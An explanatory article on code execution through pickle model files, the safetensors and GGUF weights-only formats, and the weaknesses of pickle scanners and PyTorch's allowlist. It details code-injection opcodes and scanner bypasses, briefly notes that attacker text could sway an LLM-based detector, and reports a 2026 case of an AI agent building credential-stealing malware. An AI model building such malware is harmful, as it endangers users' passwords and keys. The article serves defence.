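# Weights-only model formats and the security of loading neural networks

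## Why can opening a model file run someone else's code?

Weights-only model formats are file types for sharing trained neural networks. They can hold numbers and a description of those numbers, but not instructions for a computer to carry out. The best known are safetensors, which the company Hugging Face released in September 2022, and GGUF, which appeared in August 2023 and belongs to the llama.cpp family of programs. Much of the interest in them comes from a flaw in pickle, a format included with the Python programming language that most people used before and many still use. Opening a pickle file in the ordinary way runs a small program written by the file's author, with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

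A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Software stores them in named tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed type and shape. A large language model has billions of weights, and training one from scratch costs far more than most users can afford, so they download a model that someone else has trained. The largest public site for this is the Hugging Face Hub. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) reports that it hosts over 2.1 million models.

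### What a model file has to hold

To run a model, a program needs the weights, the architecture (which operations to apply to which tensors, and in what order) and settings such as the number of layers. Some files contain all of this, so a single call restores a usable model; Digregorio and colleagues call such formats self-contained. Others contain only the weights, and the user has to supply the architecture from code they already have. A file from PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, can also contain the current state of a training run and callbacks, which are functions that the training software calls at set moments (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*).

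While a program is running, all of this exists in memory as objects that point to one another, but a file is a sequence of bytes. Serialization turns the objects into bytes, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from them. JSON, a text format common on the web, can represent numbers, strings, lists and a few other types. According to the documentation of Python's *pickle* module, reading untrusted JSON does not in itself create a code execution vulnerability. Pickle can save a far wider range of Python objects, including instances of classes that users define themselves. It can do this because a pickle file contains the steps for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it opens the file.

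### Pickle as a program

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a virtual machine, an interpreter implemented in software. The program is a sequence of short instructions called opcodes, some with data attached. The interpreter keeps objects on a stack, where opcodes add them to the top or remove them, and in a memo, a numbered list of objects the program may need again. The program has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, so the interpreter executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP, and then returns the object on top of the stack.

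A pickle of plain data contains nothing unusual. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* lists the five opcodes in a pickle of one sentence. Two give the protocol version and the length of the data that follows, one pushes the text, one copies it to the memo, and the last is STOP.

An instance of a user's own class takes more steps to load. The same page shows the bytes for an instance of a class called `Data` with one attribute, `important_stuff`, whose value is "42". The program first pushes two strings, the module's name and the name `Data`. The opcode STACK_GLOBAL pops both strings, imports the module if necessary, and pushes the class. The older opcode GLOBAL does the same with names that follow it directly in the file. NEWOBJ then creates an empty instance, and the next few opcodes build a dictionary holding the attribute and its value. BUILD usually just copies this dictionary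 into the instance's attributes, but if the class defines a method called `__setstate__`, the interpreter calls that method instead, so this step can run code too.

The file in this example contains the name of the class `Data` but none of its code. Pickle stores every function and class this way, and the interpreter looks up the name on the machine that opens the file. An attacker therefore cannot put a new function directly into a pickle, but this gives very little protection because every Python installation includes `exec`, a function that runs a string of Python source code.

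To demonstrate this with a harmless file, Hugging Face pickles the message "my friend needs to know this" and then uses Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, to insert a few opcodes before it. These opcodes print a line on the screen.

| Opcode | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards, top object last |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports Python's module of built-in functions and pushes `exec` | `exec` |
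| MARK | Places a marker | `exec`, marker |
| UNICODE | Pushes a string containing a print statement | `exec`, marker, string |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one tuple, a fixed list | `exec`, (string) |
| REDUCE | Pops the tuple and the function, calls the function with the tuple as its arguments, and pushes the result | `None` |
| PROTO, FRAME | Reads the version and length of the original pickle | `None` |
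| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the friend's message | `None`, message |
| MEMOIZE | Copies the message to the memo | `None`, message |
| STOP | Pops the message and returns it | `None` |

The line appears on the screen at REDUCE, before the interpreter reaches the message. `exec` returns `None`, Python's empty value, which stays unused on the stack, and the person who opened the file gets the message intact. A hostile file can likewise deliver a working model, so a successful load is no evidence of safety. Pickle's lack of loops and conditions offers no protection, because the string passed to `exec` can contain a complete Python program that uses both.

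REDUCE has a legitimate purpose, which is to rebuild objects that cannot be restored from their attributes alone. Python lets a class define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to pass to it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file, along with the filename. When the file's author saves the object, Python calls `__reduce__` on the author's machine and writes the function's name and arguments into the pickle. When someone else loads the pickle, the interpreter calls the named function on that person's machine. The author can write a `__reduce__` method that returns any function that exists on the machine of the person loading it, and that person does not need a copy of the author's class.

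REDUCE is one of six opcodes that Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) tie to code execution in *Models Are Codes*, after reviewing the full set by hand. The others are GLOBAL and four that create instances of classes. An import can run code even with no call after it, because Python runs a module's top-level statements when it first imports the module.

When Python 2.3 came out in 2003, its developers abandoned "any pretense" that loading untrusted pickles might be safe, according to comments in the source code. They also removed the old safety checks from the unpickling code, reasoning that nobody had done a sufficient security analysis and that no use of pickle justified one. The documentation now warns readers to unpickle only data they trust. That position was defensible when people mostly used pickle for their own files, but it became a problem with public model sharing, because people now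 routinely open files from strangers.

### Why PyTorch files inherited the problem

PyTorch is a Python library whose standard save function uses pickle. This conveniently let users save a table of weights, a whole model or a half-finished training run with the same call. The saved files usually end in .pt, .pth or .bin. Zhao and colleagues explain that they are essentially ZIP archives that typically contain a pickle called data.pkl. Even when an archive holds only named tensors, PyTorch has to execute data.pkl to put them back together, so opening the file does more than read a table of numbers.

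Casey and colleagues point out that two other Python tools, Dill and Joblib, extend pickle and so accept the same injected instructions. Dill can save more kinds of object than pickle, and Joblib is common for smaller statistical models. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader by default rejects any callable (a function or class that a program can invoke by name) outside a short approved list. This stops the `exec` trick above, but the file is still a pickle and PyTorch still interprets it.

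### What the attacker controls

From here on, the attacker is someone who controls the model file but not the victim's machine or its settings. The attacker can choose every byte, break the format's rules and publish the file under an attractive name, but cannot log in to the victim's computer, install a library there or switch off a protection. A reported flaw is therefore a failure of the loader if the file does harm under default settings. If the file does harm only after the user has turned on an option that permits outside code, the harm depends on the user's decision, which may have been badly informed.

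It is not hard to get such a file in front of people, because anyone with an account can upload to the Hub. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can exploit someone else's reputation, by using leaked access tokens to post from a respected account or by registering a model name that a known organisation has abandoned. Casey and colleagues also consider an attacker who swaps the file in transit.

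A malicious file can compromise a loader, the software that reads it, in three ways that need different fixes. Pickle's problem is execution by design. A loader that follows the format's specification correctly can run the file author's code because the specification allows it. There is no bug to patch, so the fix is to limit what the format can express or what the loader will accept.

Memory corruption, by contrast, is a bug. A file might list a tensor as having a thousand numbers but contain only ten of them. A careless loader, typically one written in C or C++, then reads or writes outside the memory set aside for the tensor. This can crash the program, leak data or give an attacker full control, and a correct bounds check fixes it. Even a format that contains no instructions can have this problem. Zhao and colleagues rate the array files of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work,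 as secure against code injection, but still warn of possible buffer overflows when reading them.

In a denial-of-service attack, the file makes the loader crash, hang or use up the machine's memory or disk. The attacker gains no control, but a company that loads customers' models on a shared server may lose that server for a while. The usual fix is to set limits and check sizes before allocating anything.

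Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), an update from a security company that scans the Hub, discusses archives whose entries unpack outside the intended folder. Often such an archive can only disrupt the machine, but sometimes it can overwrite a file that the system later runs automatically, which gives the attacker code execution.

### How often attackers use it

The most careful count comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran a detector called MalHug for over three months on a copy of the Hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. As of July 2024, the copy held 705,991 model repositories, of which 133,058 were empty. The team found 91 malicious models, or about one per 7,800 repositories. Of these, 76 used pickle variants and 15 abused a feature of Keras, another neural network library. Uploaders had published the malicious files, including some dataset scripts that the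 team counted separately, between March 2022 and June 2024.

Some of the 91 are researchers' proofs of concept that do no direct harm, so the number of hostile uploads among them is smaller, although no detector finds everything. Some uploads are also hard to classify. One account had uploaded ten models containing a reverse shell, code that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and gives the attacker a command line. Their descriptions said "for research use" and warned against downloading them, but the connections to outside servers worked.

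Much larger figures also circulate, but they include code that may be harmless. By 1 April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models. Each issue is a single finding, and the flagged models averaged about seven each. The company flags any ability to execute code, regardless of intent, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. That policy is reasonable for a cautious scanner, but the results would be badly wrong as a count of attacks. An earlier, smaller scan by Protect AI also counted models that use functions able to run arbitrary code, and found 3,354 among more than 400,000.

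Scanners can flag harmless code as unsafe, so a model file should be called malicious only after somebody has worked out what its code does. *Models Are Codes* found 3,775 uses in pickle files of `getattr`, a function that fetches part of an object by name and that the Hub's own scanner labels unsafe. An inspection of the arguments found no malicious uses. By comparison, `exec` appeared 27 times. JFrog (2025), a software security company, complains of a "staggering rate of false positives" in existing model scanners. JFrog sells a competing product, but the `getattr` figures are consistent with its complaint.

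*From .pth to p0wned*, an analysis by the security company Rapid7 last updated in July 2026, examines a set of PyTorch files that one account had uploaded to the Hub. When a user opened one with PyTorch's ordinary load function, the pickle inside ran a shell command. In one or more steps, that command downloaded and launched a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider operate the machine. One of the files fetched the trojan from the attacker's own Hub repository, where it was stored alongside the supposed models. The trojan then contacted its operator through Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate relay service that hid the server's location. Rapid7 does not name any victims. Two of the files were 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful neural network, and the Hub was already showing a warning about them.

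A newer case shows that pickle is only one of several ways a model can run code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports JFrog's research on an account that published a fake Llama model on 24 November 2026, which an AI agent had built to steal passwords and access keys. Two of its .bin files were malicious pickles, which current PyTorch blocks by default, but the same code was also in ordinary Python files that the model's configuration pointed to. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Before Hugging Face disabled the repositories, the account had also uploaded a second model, which the Hub showed no warning for and which contained no weights, so a pickle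 scanner had nothing to find.

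## How does a file that holds only tensors work?

A tensor's name, number type, shape and values describe it completely, so a format that can record only these gives a loader all it needs to recreate the weights. The loader doesn't have to run a program to rebuild the table of tensors, as PyTorch does when it interprets a pickle. Safetensors is close to the simplest format of this kind. GGUF has more descriptive fields, for programs that load everything from one file.

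### The safetensors layout

The first 8 bytes of a safetensors file hold a whole number, N, which is the length of the header in bytes, according to *Crate safetensors*, Hugging Face's documentation of the format's library for the Rust programming language. The number is little-endian, meaning its least significant byte comes first. The next N bytes are the header, in JSON. The rest is tensor data, one array directly after another.

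Each tensor has an entry in the header with three fields:

- `dtype` is the number type, such as F32 for 32-bit floating-point numbers or F16 for 16-bit ones.
- `shape` lists the dimensions, so [2,2] means two rows of two.
- `data_offsets` gives the positions where the tensor's bytes begin and end, counting from the start of the data. The end position is one past the last byte, so end minus start is the size.

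The header may also have an entry called `__metadata__` for free-form descriptions, in which every value must be a string.

Take a file with two tensors: "a", a two-by-two array of 32-bit numbers, and "b", a list of three 16-bit numbers. Without spaces, its header is:

```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},"b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[3],"data_offsets":[16,22]}}
```

The entry for "a" takes 55 characters, the entry for "b" takes 54, and the outer braces and the comma between the entries take 3. That makes 112 characters of one byte each. Counting from byte 0, the whole file looks like this:

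| Bytes | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 8 | The number 112 (one byte with the value 112, then seven zeros) |
| 8–119 | 112 | The JSON header |
| 120–135 | 16 | Tensor "a": four numbers of 4 bytes, row by row |
| 136–141 | 6 | Tensor "b": three numbers of 2 bytes |

The file is 142 bytes long. The library's writer pads every header with spaces to a multiple of 8 bytes, so this 112-byte header needs no padding. If "a" were named "ab", the header would be 113 bytes, the writer would add seven spaces, and the data would start at byte 128. The writer also puts wider number types first. The padding and ordering together place each tensor at an address that suits its type, so a program can use the bytes as numbers in place.

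Counting offsets from the start of the data is slightly awkward, because a program has to add 8 + N to find a tensor in the file. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024), an engineer's critique of the format, explains that offsets from the start of the file would depend on the header's length, which would in turn depend on how many digits the offsets have. Writing 136 in place of 16 makes the header longer, which can move the data again. The critique also points out that a program has to gather the details of every tensor before writing any data, and that adding a tensor later takes work proportional to the size of the whole file.

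### Loading part of a file

This layout is partly designed for speed. The header comes first and gives every tensor's position, so a program can read one tensor and leave the rest on disk, which is called lazy loading. This also works over the web. A script in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* requests the first 8 bytes of a remote file, works out N, and then requests only the header. In the file for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the header places one tensor of 768 numbers between positions 223,154,176 and 223,157,248. A program that needs only this tensor can skip the 223 megabytes before it and read 3,072 bytes.

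A tensor-only file saves the most loading time when several processors share a model and each needs a different part. Hugging Face reports that switching from ordinary PyTorch files to this format cut the loading time for BLOOM, a large open language model, from ten minutes to 45 seconds on eight GPUs.

Safetensors also suits memory mapping, in which the operating system presents a file as part of memory and fetches pieces from disk only when a program reads them. This works because the bytes on disk are already in the form the program uses for computation. Hugging Face calls this "zero-copy" but concedes that no format for neural networks quite achieves it, since a GPU has its own memory and data must always be copied there. Version 0.8.0 of the library added ordinary file reads as an alternative for machines where they work better, according to the release notes in GitHub's *Bump safetensors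 from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026).

### What the loader checks

An attacker who writes the file also writes the header, so the loader cannot take any number in it on trust. It can, however, compare the numbers with one another and with the length of the file. In version 0.7.0, whose main source file is safetensors' *tensor.rs*, the loader makes these checks before it hands over a tensor:

1. The file has at least 8 bytes, N is no more than 100,000,000, and the header ends inside the file.
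2. The header is valid text and valid JSON of the expected form. An unknown `dtype`, or a metadata value that is not a string, causes an error.
3. With the tensors sorted by position, the first starts at 0 and each of the others starts exactly where the previous one ended.
4. For each tensor, the number of elements times the width of its type equals the end position minus the start position.
5. The last tensor ends at the last byte of the file.

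The example passes. Tensor "a" starts at 0, and its 2 × 2 elements of 4 bytes end at 16. Tensor "b" starts at 16, and its three elements of 2 bytes end at 22. Adding 8 bytes for the length field and 112 for the header gives 142, the size of the file. If someone changed the shape of "b" to [4], the loader would calculate 8 bytes, find a range of only 6, and refuse the file.

The limit on N, about 100 megabytes, keeps the loader from having to parse an enormous piece of JSON. The rule about contiguous ranges limits memory use. One of the library's tests builds a file in which ten tensors all point to the same 16 bytes. A loader that accepted this file and copied each tensor separately would use ten times as much memory as the data takes on disk, and an attacker could make the ratio far higher. Hugging Face says that with this rule, loading should never take more memory than the size of the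 file.

Comparing shape with size catches the tensor from the previous section that listed a thousand numbers but contained ten. The multiplication in this check can overflow, however. A tensor of 2⁶² + 4 numbers, each 4 bytes wide, would need 2⁶⁴ + 16 bytes, which is too large for a 64-bit integer. Ordinary machine arithmetic would wrap around and give 16, so a tiny file could pass the check. The safetensors loader uses multiplication that reports the overflow, and it then rejects the file.

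The final check prevents polyglot files, which are valid in two or more formats at once. Without it, someone could append data in another format to a valid safetensors file, and a different program might open the file in that format. The developers added this kind of validation after Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the library did not properly compare the header with the size of the data.

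The specification is stricter than the software in a few places. It requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but in version 0.7.0 that check is commented out, and version 0.8.0 accepts spaces before the brace so that future writers can align data with pages of memory. The specification also forbids duplicate names, with a warning that some parsers may not enforce this. The loader does not check the values of the weights. It confirms that "a" contains four numbers, but any of them may be infinite or "not a number", the special value for an undefined result.

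### How GGUF differs

A model in safetensors usually comes with separate files for its settings and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units the model processes. GGUF is designed to hold everything a program needs to load the model in one file. Its specification, *gguf.md*, is part of ggml, the library that does the numerical work in llama.cpp. Developers normally train a model in PyTorch or a similar library and then convert it to GGUF.

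A GGUF file contains the following, in order:

- The four letters GGUF, a signature that programmers call a magic number.
- A 4-byte version number, which is 3 for the current layout.
- Two 8-byte counts, one of tensors and one of metadata entries.
- The metadata entries, each with a name, a code for its type, and a value. There are 13 types: integers and floating-point numbers of several sizes, true-or-false values, strings and arrays.
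- The tensor table, which gives each tensor's name, number of dimensions, dimensions, number type and starting position in the data.
- Zero bytes that fill the space up to the next multiple of the alignment, which is 32 unless the metadata sets another value.
- The tensor data, in which every tensor starts at a multiple of the alignment.

For comparison, a GGUF file could hold tensors "a" and "b" with a single metadata entry, `general.architecture`, set to `llama`. (A working Llama model would need several more entries.) The signature, version and counts take 24 bytes, the metadata entry takes 45 and the tensor table takes 74, for a total of 143. Seventeen zero bytes of padding follow, so the data starts at byte 160. Tensor "a" fills bytes 160 to 175, and "b" starts at byte 192, the next multiple of 32. These numbers include the 8-byte length that GGUF puts before every string. A GGUF loader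 has to check each of those lengths, whereas safetensors has one length field and leaves the rest to a JSON parser.

GGUF's tensor table gives each tensor's starting position but not its end, so the loader has to calculate the size from the dimensions and the number type. This is harder than in safetensors because many GGUF types are quantized, meaning they pack weights into blocks at reduced precision, often around four bits per weight, so that large models fit on ordinary computers. A safetensors header also includes the end position, which is redundant but lets the loader check the tensor's shape against it.

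| | safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|
| Tensors | Named arrays of 20 number types (version 0.7.0) | Named arrays of up to four dimensions, including many quantized types |
| Metadata | Strings only | Numbers, true-or-false values, strings and nested arrays |
| Architecture | No standard field | A name such as `llama`, with settings such as the number of layers |
| Signature and version | Neither | The letters GGUF, then a version number |
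| Trailing bytes | Forbidden, and the loader rejects them | No explicit rule in the specification |
| Embedded templates | No standard field, though a metadata string could contain one | A standard field for a chat template |
| Byte order | Always little-endian | Normally little-endian, with no marker for files that are not |

The gap on quantized types may narrow. Hugging Face announced plans in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) to formalise support for two popular block-quantized schemes without changing the format for existing users.

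Safetensors files have no signature or version number, which is a modest weakness. A program has to recognise the format from the file's name or by trying to parse it, and future developers have no standard field for marking a change of layout. The engineer at mmapped.blog proposes a variant with both, arguing that "all self-respecting file formats need versioning".

The chat template is the only item in the table that is a program. This short program is written in Jinja, a language for formatting text, and turns a conversation into the exact text a model reads. A GGUF parser treats it like any other string, but the software that later prepares the conversation may run it.

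### Why the file cannot choose a function

The `exec` trick works because Python's interpreter looks up and calls whichever function a pickle names. A safetensors loader has no such lookup.

Every field in a safetensors header has a fixed use. The loader uses N as a length, shapes and positions in the arithmetic described above, and tensor names as labels in a table. If an attacker names a tensor `exec`, the loader treats that name as a label like any other. The `dtype` field comes closest to choosing the loader's behaviour, because it determines the width the loader uses for each number. But it can only select from 20 types that the library's developers wrote in advance, and any other name causes an error.

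Like any input, a safetensors file affects which branches of the loader's code run. For instance, a bad offset triggers an error message. But the file cannot add a branch or call a function that the loader's developers did not already call. In that sense, the common description that "the file chooses values but never functions" is right. GGUF works the same way. Its type codes select from fixed lists, and a program compares the architecture's name with those it already supports. The specification gives no way to import code for an unfamiliar architecture.

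A file that holds only tensors can still contain code. Any sequence of bytes is a valid array of 8-bit integers, so the data section could contain the full text of a Python program or machine instructions. This code does not run, because the loader only copies or maps the bytes as numbers. The safety of a weights-only format therefore comes from how the loader treats the bytes, and users do not need to check them for malicious code. A safetensors loader does not have to identify which of the many callables on a machine are dangerous, as a scanner or restricted loader for pickle does.

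PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a project page from the foundation that now hosts the format, says that loading such a file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". This is true only under two conditions.

The safety of a tensor-only file depends partly on a correct parser, because memory corruption can give an attacker control even if the file names no function. Parser bugs have been a problem for GGUF. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an integer overflow in llama.cpp's parser that allowed out-of-bounds reads and writes. The flaw is rated 8.9 out of 10 for severity in the entry, and llama.cpp's developers have fixed it.

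The safetensors library has the advantage of being short and written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory corruption unless a programmer opts out. Hugging Face puts it at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older scientific data format that Keras has used. The 400 figure looks out of date, since the main source file for version 0.7.0 has almost 900 lines before its tests begin, including comments. One person can still read all of it, which is hardly practical for HDF5. *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, an announcement by EleutherAI, one of the three organisations behind the 2023 audit, reports no critical flaw leading to code execution but acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

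The other condition is that the program calling the loader treats metadata as data. The safetensors loader returns each metadata string as a string and can't control what the program does with it. If a developer stored a pickle as text in `__metadata__` and wrote a program that unpickled it after loading, a hostile file could pass all the checks above and still run its author's code. That example is contrived, but GGUF's chat template is a string that software is supposed to run, so its safety depends on how tightly that software restricts it.

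### What the format gives up

Hugging Face's *safetensors*, an older introduction to the project, rates ten file formats on safety, flexibility and other properties. It counts a format as flexible if people can save custom code in it and use that code later "with zero extra code". Only pickle and the PaddlePaddle library's pdparams format fully qualify, and both fail on safety. The introduction describes its comparison as personal and "probably biased", but bias does not explain this result. If a file can contain custom code that works as soon as someone loads it, then loading a stranger's file means running whatever code the stranger put in it. A sandbox could limit the damage, but the code could still attempt the same actions.

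The example file contains a two-by-two array and a list of three numbers, but it doesn't specify what a network should do with them. The user also needs a program that defines the architecture and uses tensors with those names and shapes. Libraries such as Hugging Face's transformers already include this code for common models and read the settings from a configuration file. Llama.cpp also has its own code for each architecture it supports. A new architecture can't be used until a developer writes code for it.

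Ggml's specification suggests storing the computation graph (the network's sequence of operations) in the GGUF file, so that a program could run architectures its developers had never seen. This is still only a proposal, and it would give the file's author considerably more influence over what the program does.

Saving a half-finished training run also takes more work. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, often keeps running averages and other arrays. A tensor file can hold these numbers, but not the optimizer's code, callbacks or instances of a user's own classes. Resuming training then means saving the numerical parts, recreating the objects from source code and putting the numbers back, while a pickle might have done all of this in one call.

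Some of the format's limitations come directly from the loader's checks. Many language models use one large tensor in both the input and output layers. A pickle can record that two names refer to the same object, but safetensors does not allow two entries to point to the same bytes. The user has to store the tensor twice, or store it once and reconnect it in code. For a similar reason, the user has to copy a view of every second column of a larger tensor into a compact array before the library can save it.

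How much safety the user keeps depends on where the missing code comes from. If it is in a library the user already has and trusts, downloading another model adds no new code to the machine. If it comes from the same repository as the weights, the uploader again chooses what runs, as with the Python files that accompanied the fake Llama model of November 2026.

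## Can pickle be restricted enough to be as safe?

A new format doesn't make existing pickle files safer, and some of those files hold things a tensor file can't, such as optimizer objects and whole models. The main alternative is to keep pickle and limit what a file can do. A scanner checks the file before anyone loads it and warns about dangerous contents. A restricted unpickler loads the file but permits only the callables on a list.

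### What scanners miss

Scanners are the most widely deployed protection for pickle models, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The Hugging Face Hub runs several of them on uploads, including the open-source picklescan. Picklescan reads the pickle without executing it, finds the callables that the file imports, and compares them with a denylist of dangerous ones such as `exec`.

A denylist has to name everything an attacker could use, and Python offers a great many options. Picklescan's list once lacked a standard-library function that starts other programs, as PyPA Advisory Database's *Picklescan Bypasses Unsafe Globals Check using pty.spawn* (2026) records. In March 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25456 · Pypi · Picklescan* (2026) listed at least seven more standard-library modules that could run commands or evaluate code but were not blocked by the latest version. Picklescan reported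 no issues in a malicious file that imported them. Code outside the standard library adds more candidates. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 133 exploitable functions, all ordinary parts of existing software.

Picklescan's developers can add each missing name to its denylist once somebody reports it, but this doesn't solve the problem of indirect calls. Python has functions that take a name as text and return the object with that name. A pickle can call one of these and then call whatever it returns. Picklescan finds only the lookup function among the imports, because the dangerous function's name appears only as a string. GitHub Advisory Database's *PickleScan's pkgutil.resolve_name has a universal blocklist bypass* (2026) points out that this defeats every entry on the denylist. Its suggested fixes, which Fluid Attacks' *Security controls bypass or absence In picklescan* reproduces,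 include blocking the known lookup functions, but the advisory warns that an attacker could find others and recommends treating unknown callables as dangerous by default.

Scanners also fail when they read a file differently from the loader. Because STACK_GLOBAL takes its two names from the stack, a scanner that doesn't run the program has to search earlier opcodes for them. Picklescan and Protect AI's ModelScan searched the wrong range, according to the PyPA Advisory Database's *Picklescan has pickle parsing logic flaw* (2026). Packaging causes similar failures, because machine learning libraries can open pickles inside several kinds of archive. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on seven files that exploit this, and none of the scanners could process any of the files. *The Art of Hide and Seek* also tested four scanners on nine exploits that cause scanner errors,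 and seven of the exploits got past all four.

Qin and colleagues found another gap in a little-used feature of pickle. A file can refer to a callable by a number that Python looks up in a table, but a malicious pickle can change the table first. ModelScan processed both of their test files and reported nothing. Picklescan flagged them only because it didn't recognise the module that manages the table.

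A stricter scanner produces more false alarms. Fickling, the Trail of Bits tool, by default allows little beyond a few built-in types, and in the *DITTO* tests it flagged 99.6% of the benign models it could scan. Picklescan flagged 177 of 697 (25.4%). Many of the false alarms concerned `getattr`, which YOLO image-recognition models use legitimately to rebuild themselves. A scanner often can't tell from a callable's name whether a file is malicious, because that depends on the arguments.

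### Detectors that look beyond names

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, also called *DITTO*, that takes the arguments into account. It lets the real library open the file, then intercepts the pickle just before Python would interpret it. It follows the opcodes without making any sensitive call, and records the arguments each call would have received. For one malicious file it recorded 258 states, only two of which mattered for security. A large language model then checks whether the states that matter look like normal model loading.

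On a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious files, *DITTO* detected every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. The older scanners did far worse, but the team that designed the new one also assembled the benchmark, partly from the cases that had inspired the design. The language model also reads strings that the attacker wrote, which could include text meant to change its verdict.

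Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, took a simpler approach and trained classifiers on opcode frequencies, meaning each opcode's share of all the opcodes in a file. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained and tested it on 727 files from the Hub, 648 benign and 79 malicious.

SafePickle has a reported F1 score of 90.01%, compared with 62.75% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The comparison somewhat overstates SafePickle's lead, because its score appears to average the F1 for malicious files with the F1 for benign files, while the scanners' scores count malicious files only. SafePickle caught 87.5% of malicious files and passed 96.92% of benign ones, which fits a test set in which it caught 14 of 16 and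 passed 126 of 130. Those counts give an F1 of about 82% for malicious files, still higher than the best scanner's score on this data, and an average of 90.01% when benign files are included. SafePickle also detected all nine evasive files that the team rebuilt from *The Art of Hide and Seek*, and took less than a millisecond per file.

SafePickle's classifier, trained on the team's own data, did much worse on the dataset that Kellas and colleagues had assembled for PickleBall. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the benign ones. The reported F1 is 81.22%, lower than picklescan's 86.79% on the same dataset. Even 81.22% looks too high, since these rates would give about 59% with the dataset's 82 malicious and 255 benign files. Error rates for pickle scanners evidently depend a lot on who chose the files. Picklescan passed 92.55% of the benign files in this dataset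 but none of those in SafePickle's own.

Opcode frequencies also omit names and arguments, so a pickle that calls `exec` can have the same frequencies as one that calls a harmless function. Inserting five opcodes, as in the `exec` example, into a pickle of 10,000 changes no frequency by more than about 0.05 percentage points. Such a detector may work well on the malicious files now in circulation, but a careful attacker has an obvious way to adapt.

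### PyTorch's allowlist

PyTorch's restricted unpickler avoids most of these problems by checking each opcode as it executes the pickle. PyTorch introduced it in version 1.13 as the option `weights_only=True`, which still loads a pickle file despite its name. According to PyTorch's documentation, it has been the default since version 2.6 unless the calling program supplies its own pickle module.

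PyTorch's `weights_only` option replaces Python's pickle interpreter with a smaller one. In PyTorch 2.6.0, the smaller interpreter handles 34 of pickle's 68 opcodes and raises an error on any other. The most important change is to the GLOBAL opcode. Python's interpreter imports whatever module the file names, but PyTorch's joins the module and function names into one string and looks it up in a dictionary that PyTorch has prepared. If the string is there, the interpreter pushes the corresponding object onto the stack; otherwise, loading stops.

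The `exec` example therefore fails at its first opcode, before the interpreter reaches the string with the print statement. The file also can't make Python import a new module, so it can't run code that way. Indirect calls fail too, because the general-purpose lookup functions aren't in the dictionary either.

The dictionary covers what a table of weights needs: tensor and number types, a few containers such as sets and ordered dictionaries, and about a dozen functions that rebuild tensors from raw data. Several other opcodes have their own checks:

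- REDUCE calls a function only if it is on the list.
- NEWOBJ creates instances of listed classes only.
- BUILD changes the attributes of listed types only.
- APPEND adds items to genuine lists only.

If a model needs something else, the user can add it to the list, and the error message explains how. Even then, PyTorch refuses anything from `os`, `sys` and two related modules. Large libraries make these additions for their users. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, for example, documents how its training library registers its own classes with PyTorch. Every addition gives whoever made the file another callable to use with arguments of their choice, so a user who adds one has to trust it with hostile input. PyTorch's message mentions only trust in the class or function, which is a weaker test.

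### Two failures of the restricted unpickler

In April 2025 GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw that let a file run arbitrary code even when loaded with `weights_only=True`. It affected versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0 fixed it and also made the option the default, so the flaw affected users who had turned the option on themselves, presumably for security.

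Public accounts of the cause differ. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025), written by the researchers who found the vulnerability, traces it to TorchScript, a PyTorch format that can contain a model's program as well as its weights. They found that the loading function still accepted TorchScript files with the option on, and that the TorchScript engine had vulnerabilities of its own. A comment on a Red Hat bug report, Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), instead attributes the problem to an old file layout based on tar archives. PyTorch could load such files only in the unsafe way, and did so regardless of the option until the fix added a check. In both accounts, the attack bypasses the allowlist. A restricted mode protects users only if it covers every kind of file the loading function accepts.

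CVE-2026-24747 was a bug in the restricted interpreter itself. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), published in January, describes two missing checks. The opcodes SETITEM and SETITEMS normally put entries into a dictionary. PyTorch's interpreter checked that the target of APPEND was a list but didn't check the target of these two opcodes, so a file could apply them to other kinds of object and corrupt memory. PyTorch also didn't compare the number of elements a file declared for a tensor's storage with the data actually in the archive. The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and says it could lead to arbitrary code execution. Version 2.10.0 fixed it.

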